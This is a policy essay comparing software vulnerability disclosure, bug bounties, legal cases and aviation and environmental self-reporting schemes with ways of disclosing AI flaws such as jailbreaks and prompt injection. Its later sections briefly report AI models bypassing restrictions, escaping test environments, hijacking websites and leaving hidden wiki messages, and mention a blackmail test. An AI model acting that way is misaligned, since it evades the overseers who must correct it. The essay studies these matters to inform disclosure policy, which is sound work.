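The best-known evidence that vendors fix flaws faster when the public knows about them comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They compared vendors' speed before and after disclosure, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. On any given day, a vendor that hadn't yet released a fix was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day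 while the flaw was secret would take 100 days on average, but 40 days if disclosure raised that chance to 2.5%.

Researchers didn't choose at random which flaws to publish, however, and this could distort the comparison. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted figures that Arora and colleagues had released for 2001 to 2003 and reported a pattern that seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. A simple plot can mislead if researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. Arora and colleagues' estimate is more reliable because they adjusted for severity and for differences between vendors, but they could adjust only for what they could measure.

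The law may also affect how fast vendors act. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors fixed flaws that exposed or corrupted data faster than flaws that only made a service unavailable. They linked this to legislation that put more pressure on companies to protect data.

Project Zero's own figures are consistent with the claim that deadlines work. In January 2020 the team said vendors took 90 days or less to fix 97.7% of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. It later reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But Project Zero sets a deadline for every flaw, so it has no group of flaws without deadlines for comparison. Vendors may also give priority to a report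 from Google over one from an unknown student.

Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used, as Help Net Security reports in *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. They found that publishing attack code before a fix existed gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies treat the problem as more urgent. This is compatible with the findings of Arora and colleagues, who studied how public disclosure of any kind affects how fast vendors write fixes, rather than how working attack code affects the security of corporate networks.

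All of this research measures how vendors respond after someone else has found a flaw. It doesn't test whether vendors become more likely to reveal flaws that only their own staff know about, and most of AI companies' internal test results are known only to their staff.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors' best argument for secrecy was that publication would cause attacks. Researchers have tested this claim using alerts from intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for known patterns of attack.

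Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, studied more than 2.4 billion such alerts from 2006 and 2007 to find out whether it matters how a flaw reaches the public. Two companies, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid researchers for flaws, warned their own subscribers and told the vendor privately. Of the 13,249 flaws in the data, 345 came through these markets.

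There was reason to expect the markets to make security worse. A company that buys a flaw to protect its subscribers must send them some way of recognising attacks that use it, and a criminal who gets hold of this can work backwards to the flaw. The buyer also has an incentive to leak the flaw, because more attacks on companies that don't subscribe would make a subscription more valuable.

Ransbotham and colleagues found the opposite. Attackers took longer to exploit flaws that had gone through a market, and there were fewer alerts for those flaws. The researchers at first saw no difference in whether attackers exploited a flaw at all, but in the 2012 journal version of the study they concluded that the markets reduced this risk too.

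The markets may have bought different kinds of flaws from those that researchers gave away or criminals discovered first. The study could adjust for recorded features, such as how complicated an attack was, but not for everything that makes a flaw attractive to criminals. Its data came from clients of a single security company, SecureWorks.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full and limited disclosure more directly in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*. They found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure and that the first attack was likely to come sooner. The total number of attacks didn't change, so full disclosure mainly gave defenders less time.

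These studies support the coordinated approach over both older ones. Immediate publication helps attackers, so vendors have good reason to ask for time to prepare a fix. But private reporting seems to remove much of that danger, so vendors have a weaker excuse for never publishing. The studies don't cover how much a vendor loses in sales or lawsuits by admitting a flaw.

### What bug bounties show

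Companies that once threatened researchers now pay them for reporting flaws, through schemes called bug bounties. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) describes how firms and governments increasingly use these schemes because security expertise is expensive and flaws are varied. Microsoft, which refused to pay for flaws until 2013, said it had paid 344 researchers $17 million in the year to June 2025. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for others, reported payments of $81 million over about the same period.

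These sums show that companies want to know about their flaws, but not that they want the public to know. Many programmes forbid researchers to publish without the company's consent, and researchers who break this rule may lose the payment. Total payments can also rise because companies have more flaws, run more programmes or pay more for each flaw.

Handling the reports also costs money, and a channel for reporting flaws works only if somebody has time to read what arrives. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free tool that billions of devices use to transfer data, stopped paying bounties after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many written by AI.

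### The case against SolarWinds

Deadlines and bounties are customs, and they don't stop a regulator from using a company's statements against it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tested the limits of this power with SolarWinds, a Texas company whose software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' updates, which gave them access to US government agencies and large companies. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020.

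In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. Prentice reported for Reuters that the SEC accused them of concealing weaknesses in the company's security, and that the lawsuit "rattled the cybersecurity community". It was unusual for the SEC to sue a security officer personally.

In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge found that the company's December 2020 filings about the attack weren't misleading, and that several of its earlier statements about security were "puffery", too vague for investors to rely on. The main surviving claim concerned the Security Statement, a page on the company's website that described its security practices in specific terms. The SEC alleged that Brown knew the description was false.

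The surviving claim was therefore about the company's reassurances before the attack, and its admission of the attack held up in court. That should encourage prompt disclosure. But the SEC had built its case partly on SolarWinds staff's messages to each other about weak security. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal assessments, which would lead security officers to stop recording flaws. Pfaff and Sanchirico described a similar problem, in which a company avoids auditing itself because the audit leaves evidence.

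The SEC dropped its SolarWinds case on 20 November 2025 and can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. No court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent, so security officers still don't know how far a company's public assessments can legally differ from its internal ones.

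Companies have also been penalised for disclosing too little about the SolarWinds attack. In October 2024, four companies affected by the attack paid the SEC between $990,000 and $4 million each to settle charges that they had played down what happened. Unisys, which paid the most, had described the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew that two had already happened.

### The conviction of Uber's security chief

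The Uber case is the clearest example of a penalty for concealment. *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the facts.

In 2014 a hacker found a login key in publicly posted code and used it to download data on tens of thousands of Uber's drivers. The FTC began investigating Uber's data security shortly after the breach became public. Uber then hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He gave the FTC a presentation on Uber's security and testified about how the company encrypted data.

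In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber again in much the same way. They downloaded the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme instead of telling the FTC. In return, the hackers signed an agreement that called the theft "research", and promised to delete the data and keep quiet. Sullivan later approved statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted this kind of data.

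Uber appointed a new chief executive in 2017, and Sullivan misled him about the breach. When the new chief executive learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to probation.

Sullivan's lawyers instead presented the payment as a way of resolving a security incident through the bounty programme, in *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024). The appeals court ruled that the agreement had not made the hackers' access lawful, because a company can't authorise a break-in after it has happened. It upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to reconsider in November. Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, whose justices were due to discuss the petition on 25 June 2026, according to the court's *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner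 v. United States* (2026).

The conviction doesn't create a general duty to disclose breaches, because the obstruction charge required proof that Sullivan knew of an ongoing investigation and intended to impede it. The court didn't decide whether someone with no personal duty to speak could be guilty just for staying silent. It didn't need to, because Uber admittedly had a duty to tell the FTC, and the court was sure the jury would have found that Sullivan caused the company to breach that duty.

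Uber also faced penalties for concealing the breach. The FTC withdrew from a negotiated settlement and imposed a stricter one with more reporting requirements. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the US states. Federal prosecutors agreed in 2022 not to charge the company, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach.

Disclosing the second breach in 2016 would also have hurt Uber, because it would have shown the FTC that the company had repeated the mistake under investigation and that Sullivan's recent testimony was unreliable. A company has the strongest motive to hide a failure when a regulator is already investigating a similar one, but that is also when hiding it is most dangerous for the staff involved. OpenAI and Anthropic, which the FTC is now investigating, are in a similar position.

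### Compulsory reports to governments

China and the European Union now require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities, but they differ in which flaws must be reported and what happens to the reports. The United States has mostly tried to encourage voluntary sharing, for example with a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
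| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of reporting | September 2021 | 11 September 2026 |
| What companies must report | Flaws they learn of in their products | Flaws that attackers are already using; severe security incidents |
| Deadline | 48 hours | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later |
| Recipient | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

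Under the Chinese rule, the ministry usually learns of a flaw before there is a fix. The rule restricts what researchers may publish before a fix is available, and forbids them to share unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rule also covers foreign companies' products in China.

Critics worry that the reports give China's state hackers flaws to exploit. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, traced how the ministry shares the flaws it receives and found that the recipients included a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, which has run hacking campaigns. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the rule was a likely reason.

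This evidence is circumstantial. Cary and Del Rosso showed that intelligence officers could see the reports, but nobody has publicly traced any attack to a specific report. Chinese hackers might have used more unknown flaws anyway as they became more skilled, or defenders might have become better at noticing when they did. Even so, a vendor that thinks its report might help an intelligence agency carry out attacks has a good reason to delay it, or to avoid looking for flaws.

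The Chinese government has punished a company for not telling it promptly about a software flaw. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business followed coordinated disclosure by privately telling the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the business for six months.

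EU legislators faced a similar objection in October 2023, when more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the draft Cyber Resilience Act would give dozens of government agencies a live database of unfixed flaws. The experts said that spies could misuse the database or hackers could steal it. They wanted the law to ban agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

The final law doesn't contain that ban, but it limits the danger in other ways. Companies have to report a flaw only if attackers are already using it, so a report rarely reveals a flaw that no attacker knew about. The national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries, and in exceptional cases ENISA gets only an outline until the danger has passed. The company must also tell affected customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

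The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Act, reporting alone must not increase a company's liability, but this doesn't clearly prevent a regulator or plaintiff from using the facts in the report as evidence that the product was badly made. The duty has applied for less than three months, so there is no useful evidence yet on whether companies comply.

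From December 2027, the Act will also address silent patching. A company that fixes a flaw will have to publish a description of it, including how serious it is and which products it affects, even if the company's own staff discovered it. The company may delay publication until customers have had a chance to install the fix. This will legally require companies to admit flaws that no outsider has found, which researchers' deadlines could not do.

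## Can software's disclosure procedure handle jailbreaks and misbehaving models?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works for AI flaws that resemble ordinary security holes, such as one that lets a stranger read a user's files through an AI agent. It works less well for jailbreaks, because the developer may have no complete fix to release before the disclosure deadline. It barely applies to misbehaviour that a developer finds in its own training runs, because no outsider knows enough to threaten to publish it.

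OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public bug bounties. Both pay for some jailbreaks through private programmes, but participants have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

### How AI flaws differ from software flaws

The software procedure depends on the finder and vendor agreeing that a flaw exists, the vendor being able to fix it, and the finder being free to publish. With AI flaws, at least one of these conditions is often not met.

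| | Typical software flaw | Jailbreak | Misbehaviour in training or internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it clearly a flaw? | Usually | Often disputed | Depends on what the developer intended |
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually | Often only a partial one | Uncertain; retraining may make it rarer |
| Who has to fix it? | Usually one vendor | Sometimes several developers | The developer |
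| Who can find it? | The vendor or outsiders | The developer or outsiders | Usually only the developer |
| Do the details help attackers? | Yes, until customers install the fix | Yes, possibly for as long as people use the model | Usually not much |

A correct software patch removes the flaw, whereas defences against jailbreaks mostly make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers against jailbreaks cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 15 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

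A developer can often block one jailbreak, as Anthropic did with a new classifier after Amazon's report in June. But the classifier also interrupted harmless coding requests more often, because a programmer looking for security flaws in her own software may ask the same questions as a criminal. With an open model, the developer can't impose even a partial fix, since other people already have copies.

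This makes it hard to set a deadline. If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak after 90 days and the developer still can't block it, attackers get a method that may work for months. If the researcher agrees to wait for a complete fix, the developer may never face a deadline. The researcher could instead publish that a jailbreak exists and how often it works, but not the attack itself.

An account of how a model cheated on a test rarely gives an attacker anything to use, so the usual reason for keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is much weaker for misbehaviour in training than for jailbreaks.

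### Which flaws AI companies pay for

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the public disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, from the largest model developers to makers of AI apps. It found that 96 of them (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

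Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. The remaining companies might still accept a jailbreak report under their general rules, but a researcher couldn't tell from the policy.

Companies were more willing to accept reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something like a web page so that another person's AI system follows them. Ten of the 14 policies that classified prompt injection accepted such reports, and all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of that. These flaws have an obvious victim and break a familiar security rule, so companies can treat them much like conventional hacking.

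Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing them all may be "completely infeasible". Other companies gave similar reasons for excluding AI flaws more generally. OpenAI said they couldn't be fixed directly, Meta said they couldn't be reproduced consistently, and Skyscanner, a travel search company, said some were acceptable behaviour for a language model.

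Google's first reason is sound if the jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear at its user, but not if the model helps that user make a weapon, because the victims would be outside the session. The lack of a complete fix is a better reason, because a company that paid for every new jailbreak might never stop paying. But it doesn't justify keeping the public from knowing how often the safeguards fail.

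Piao and colleagues also point out that conventional computer systems are too complex to secure completely, and that software companies have long sold products first and fixed them later. Software and AI therefore differ partly in degree.

Their study covers only public policies, up to August 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangers that don't count as conventional security flaws. It covers, for example, prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. The threshold allows for AI flaws that don't appear on every attempt, a problem that seldom arises in software bounties.

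Jailbreaks remain outside the programme. OpenAI may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This test favours flaws that can be fixed like software bugs. Someone who reports a general weakness in how a model judges requests could earn nothing, even if the weakness is far more dangerous, because nobody can name the steps that would remove it.

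OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many harmful requests) that get past their biology safeguards. In the spring round of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a participant had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five test questions without setting off its moderation. In July OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000.

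Software flaws can earn larger rewards than jailbreaks. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical flaws in its software, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). But the base reward for an ordinary critical flaw in a core product is at most $30,000, less than the top reward for a biology jailbreak, so OpenAI evidently values some jailbreak reports highly.

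The bigger difference is who may publish. Under its policy for software flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Participants in its jailbreak programme may not reveal any jailbreak without express consent, even one Anthropic has already resolved, though Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology programme.

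The prompts could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But Anthropic's agreement also covers details about the safeguards and the models being tested, so a participant can't warn the public, even in general terms, that the company has left a serious weakness unfixed. The company benefits from outside testing without the deadline that put pressure on software vendors.

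Other people can still test the models without joining. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### FLARE-AI: one report for several developers

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the researcher who finds it has to decide whom to tell. Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy, which it replaced in May 2026, asked people to report such flaws separately to every affected company. If the researcher tells only one developer, the others' models may remain vulnerable.

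*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The paper found little evidence that AI developers shared the reports they received with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

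Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then built an open-source reporting system. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
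3. Otherwise, the system asks questions that depend on the earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.
4. The system produces a report in a standard format that recipients' software can read. It suggests developers, security agencies and databases that should receive it.
5. The reporter chooses the recipients, and the system sends the report to all of them. Alternatively, the reporter can download it and send it privately.

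FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so a researcher doesn't first have to work out whether a company would call it a security problem, a safety problem or neither. It also doesn't store reports centrally by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. But an unfixed jailbreak sent to a dozen organisations could leak from any of them.

FLARE-AI mainly helps people prepare reports and send them to the right place. Companies take part voluntarily, and a developer that receives a report can still reject it as out of scope. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. It also isn't designed to satisfy legal reporting duties, such as those to the EU's AI Office.

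### MLCommons: publishing results without the attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds tests for AI systems, publishes how well models resist jailbreaks but restricts access to the attacks.

*Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, such as violent crime and privacy. Each model received the plain requests and then versions disguised with known kinds of jailbreak. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share to the disguised versions.

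Across all the models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests or learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. The automated judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

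MLCommons decided separately how much of each kind of evidence to release:

| Evidence | Who can see it |
| --- | --- |
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | The public |
| Results for each category of harm or attack, averaged over all models | The public |
| Scoring rules and the judges' measured error rates | The public |
| Each model's results for a particular category of harm or attack | Authorised auditors and researchers |
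| Exact prompts, attack code and models' responses | Authorised auditors and researchers |

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding the attacks: criminals could use them, and developers could train their models to resist those particular prompts without making the models safer in general. They treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one.

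MLCommons withheld each model's results by category for a different reason, which was that it could not yet give reliable margins of error. Child-safety experts told it that these results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and it expects to publish them, but only once the margins are reliable. The delay protects companies from inaccurate accusations as well as the public from misuse.

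The approach could reduce the penalty for transparency, because readers see every tested model's result at once. Anthropic got the first headlines about blackmail because it had published its test alone. In this case, developers could also refuse publication of a bad result only if their model's licence or terms of use prohibited such testing, and no model's did.

However, the benchmark leaves out closed models such as Claude and covers only single-message attacks. It doesn't test agents that use tools, like those that caused the break-ins of 2026. The only outside check so far has been one member organisation's review of how MLCommons implemented the attacks. Readers therefore have to trust MLCommons, though that is better than having to trust each developer's account of its own model.

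A benchmark can't replace coordinated disclosure either, because it compares models on known kinds of attack, and a researcher who finds a new kind still needs somewhere to report it.

### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Researchers who test AI models may break the company's terms of service, which often prohibit attempts to get round safeguards. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe researchers losing their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also report, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that other researchers delayed their work, chose less sensitive subjects or shared findings only with people they knew.

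They propose that AI companies make two commitments to people doing research in good faith:

- **A legal safe harbour:** the company would not take legal action against researchers who follow its rules for testing and disclosing flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour:** the company would not suspend their accounts for that research.

The second is harder to provide, because a researcher's attempts to jailbreak a model may look just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts. Alternatively, companies could suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. This would keep the normal safeguards in place, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting.

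In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such a safe harbour. Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that some companies supported the idea but many of their legal teams were wary. Several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them.

Companies have since granted some of the legal protection. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the policies that didn't. But a clause may not cover the research that Longpre and colleagues had in mind. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith, "in our sole determination". It excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to report them by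 email instead, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who tests for them. The policy also doesn't mention keeping the researcher's account open.

In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour specifically for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Anthropic uses HackerOne, but the field for this safe harbour was blank in its policy record from May.

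Governments have done less. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. In June 2025, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues), written by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, endorsed safe harbours for outside evaluators. California's SB 53, passed later that year, protects some employees who report dangers but gives outside researchers no equivalent protection.

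All of these safe harbours protect the person who finds a flaw, not the company whose model has it. If a researcher publishes evidence that a developer's safeguards fail, the developer can't sue her or, in the fuller version, close her account. But the developer can still lose customers, and a regulator can still use her findings against it. Legal protection for Amazon, which found the jailbreak that led to the June export controls, would not have helped Anthropic. Protecting companies that report their own failures would take a separate rule.

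A safe harbour for researchers could still make companies more candid by increasing the chance that someone else will expose a flaw. In the earlier worked example, a company voluntarily disclosed a known failure once that chance passed 0.4. More outside testing could raise the chance above 0.4 for jailbreaks of public models.

### Misbehaviour that no outsider sees

Outside testing adds much less pressure when a model misbehaves during training or inside the company. If OpenAI's agents had left their German wiki messages on the company's own servers, a safe harbour would have given researchers permission to look for the messages but no access to the servers.

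There may be many such cases. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed restrictions, escaped test environments or hijacked websites, according to an Axios report summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Security Incidents* (Quintet, 2026). OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Many of the incidents may be trivial or repeat the same mistake, so the low number doesn't mean that OpenAI hid thousands of serious failures.

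Anthropic's software bounty treats several flaws with the same underlying cause as one, and developers could do the same for misbehaving models. They would publish one report on each cause of misbehaviour, so that thousands of edits to one wiki would be a single entry, and state how many times the misbehaviour occurred and how many runs they searched.

The deadline is harder to adapt. When a model misbehaves in training, the deadline would have to run from the date the developer's own staff noticed, and outsiders would usually learn that date only if the company or one of its employees told them.

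## Do people and firms report more when the law protects them?

When outsiders can't find a failure, someone inside the company has to report it. Regulators in aviation, pollution control and cybersecurity have tried to encourage this by promising legal protection to those who report failures.

Pilots and air traffic controllers seem to report more when the law protects them. The evidence for companies is weaker. Companies that report their own environmental violations tend to be those that regulators already inspect often. Nobody has shown that the US law protecting companies that share cyber-threat data made them share much more.

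### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of accident six weeks earlier, but TWA's pilots had not heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA soon began collecting the reports instead.

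Anyone involved in aviation, including mechanics and flight attendants, can file a safety report, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA removes the names and publishes a selection of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime.

The scheme at first gave reporters near-complete immunity, but the FAA came to see this as an obstacle to enforcing its rules, and the protection is now narrower. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and tells NASA. If the FAA learns of it from radar records, it can still find that she broke the rules, but it waives the fine or suspension, as the law firm Shackelford explains. She doesn't get the waiver if she acted deliberately, committed a crime, had an accident or showed she wasn't competent to fly.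 CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* adds that she must report within 10 days and must not have had another violation in the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year. According to the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file one to get the waiver. Many reports therefore depend on pilots' fear that the FAA will find out about the violation anyway.

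The total doesn't show how many of these people would have stayed silent without protection. In 2004 congressional auditors found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring how well the scheme worked. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of companies that report their own pollution violations, cites this finding.

### Denmark's reform of 2001

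Denmark is a better comparison, because the protection that people who reported incidents had in practice changed twice. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the aviation authority to release the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

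In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why its members didn't report their mistakes. Parliament then voted unanimously for a new law, which took effect in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes its main provisions:

- Pilots, controllers and certified mechanics must report certain events, and the state can fine them if they don't.
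- Nobody may prosecute or discipline them on the basis of a report that they file within 72 hours.
- Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaks their confidentiality commits an offence.
- The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

An employer can still retrain a controller or take him off duty for safety reasons. The law also gives staff a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps his protection only if he has reported it too.

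According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of legal protection, compared with 15 the year before. But reports of aircraft getting too close to each other, the most comparable category, rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the additional reports were about other kinds of event, many of them minor.

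Reports about flight operations in Denmark rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The paper also states that the Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen's figures.

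It is hard to say how much of this was due to legal protection, because the same law made reporting compulsory. Denmark's air traffic company, Naviair, also briefed its controllers on the new system and set up a department with six investigators.

A Dutch case better isolates the effect of prosecution. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Moxon writes that incident reports then fell by half. If so, the prosecution discouraged controllers from reporting even though no one was punished. The figure came from air traffic agencies, which had an interest in discouraging prosecutions.

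A regulator's informal promise of leniency may not be enough to persuade people to report. New Zealand's aviation authority tried to take legal action only against recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offence. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the authority believed many people hesitated to report because of this.

### Did the Danish reports make flying safer?

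The best Danish evidence concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The reports revealed many near misses of this kind, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign to prevent them. Christensen gives these figures for private aviation:

| Year | Runway incursions |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

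The authority also learned that the problem was mostly at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. It could hardly have learned this from accidents, which are too rare to show a pattern.

The rise in 2003 may only mean that the campaign prompted pilots to report more. The later fall is more encouraging, because no general collapse in reporting could explain it. But there was no comparison group, so other causes, such as fewer training flights at that airport, remain possible.

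### Companies that report their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. If a company finds that it has broken an environmental law, tells the agency and fixes the problem, the EPA reduces or waives part of the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell's theoretical work recommended this kind of discount.

An EPA penalty has two parts, one based on the severity of the violation and one that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. Suppose a factory saved $50,000 by not installing a filter, and the severity part of its penalty would be $200,000. If the company qualifies for the full discount, the EPA waives the $200,000 but can still collect the $50,000 so that the company doesn't profit from the violation.

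The EPA sets nine conditions for the full discount. The most important are that the company:

- found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, not through monitoring that the law already required
- reported it within 21 days, before a regulator would probably have discovered it
- corrected it, usually within 60 days, and took steps to prevent another
- had not committed a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years
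- had not caused serious harm or an imminent and substantial danger

A company that meets every condition except the systematic search gets 75% off the severity penalty. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify, and it doesn't routinely ask for their audit reports. This partly addresses Pfaff and Sanchirico's concern about the evidence that audits leave behind.

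The deadline was originally 10 days. FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin* reports that 53 of the first 274 disclosures arrived late, and that about half of those met every other condition. The EPA responded by extending the deadline.

Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003, according to Toffel and Short. Some had failed to install legally required pollution controls, while others had made paperwork errors, such as not reporting their emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested in 2004 that companies were mostly disclosing minor violations and keeping quiet about significant ones.

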